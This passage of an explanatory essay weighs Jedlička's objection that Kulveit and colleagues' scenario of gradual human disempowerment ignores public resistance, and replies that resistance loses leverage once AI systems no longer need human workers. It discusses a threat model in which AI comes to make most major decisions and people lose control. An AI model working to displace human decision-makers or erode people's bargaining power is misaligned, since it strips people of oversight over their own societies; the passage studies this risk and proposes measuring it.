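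Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe with almost no opposition, and that they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that might stop it. Real societies argue about new technology, form movements and sometimes reverse course. Beliefs can also change events, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects some of the greatest disruption to come from people's reactions to the prospect of superhuman AI, possibly before it exists.

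He is right that resistance is likely, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that it would fail. Slow change also gives people time to notice, and Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the change, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI makes. But resistance has often succeeded because somebody needed the people who resisted. Workers won shorter hours by striking, and a strike achieves little once the machines can run without the strikers. People would have the most bargaining power early on, when wages might still be rising and it would be hardest to persuade anyone that there was a problem.
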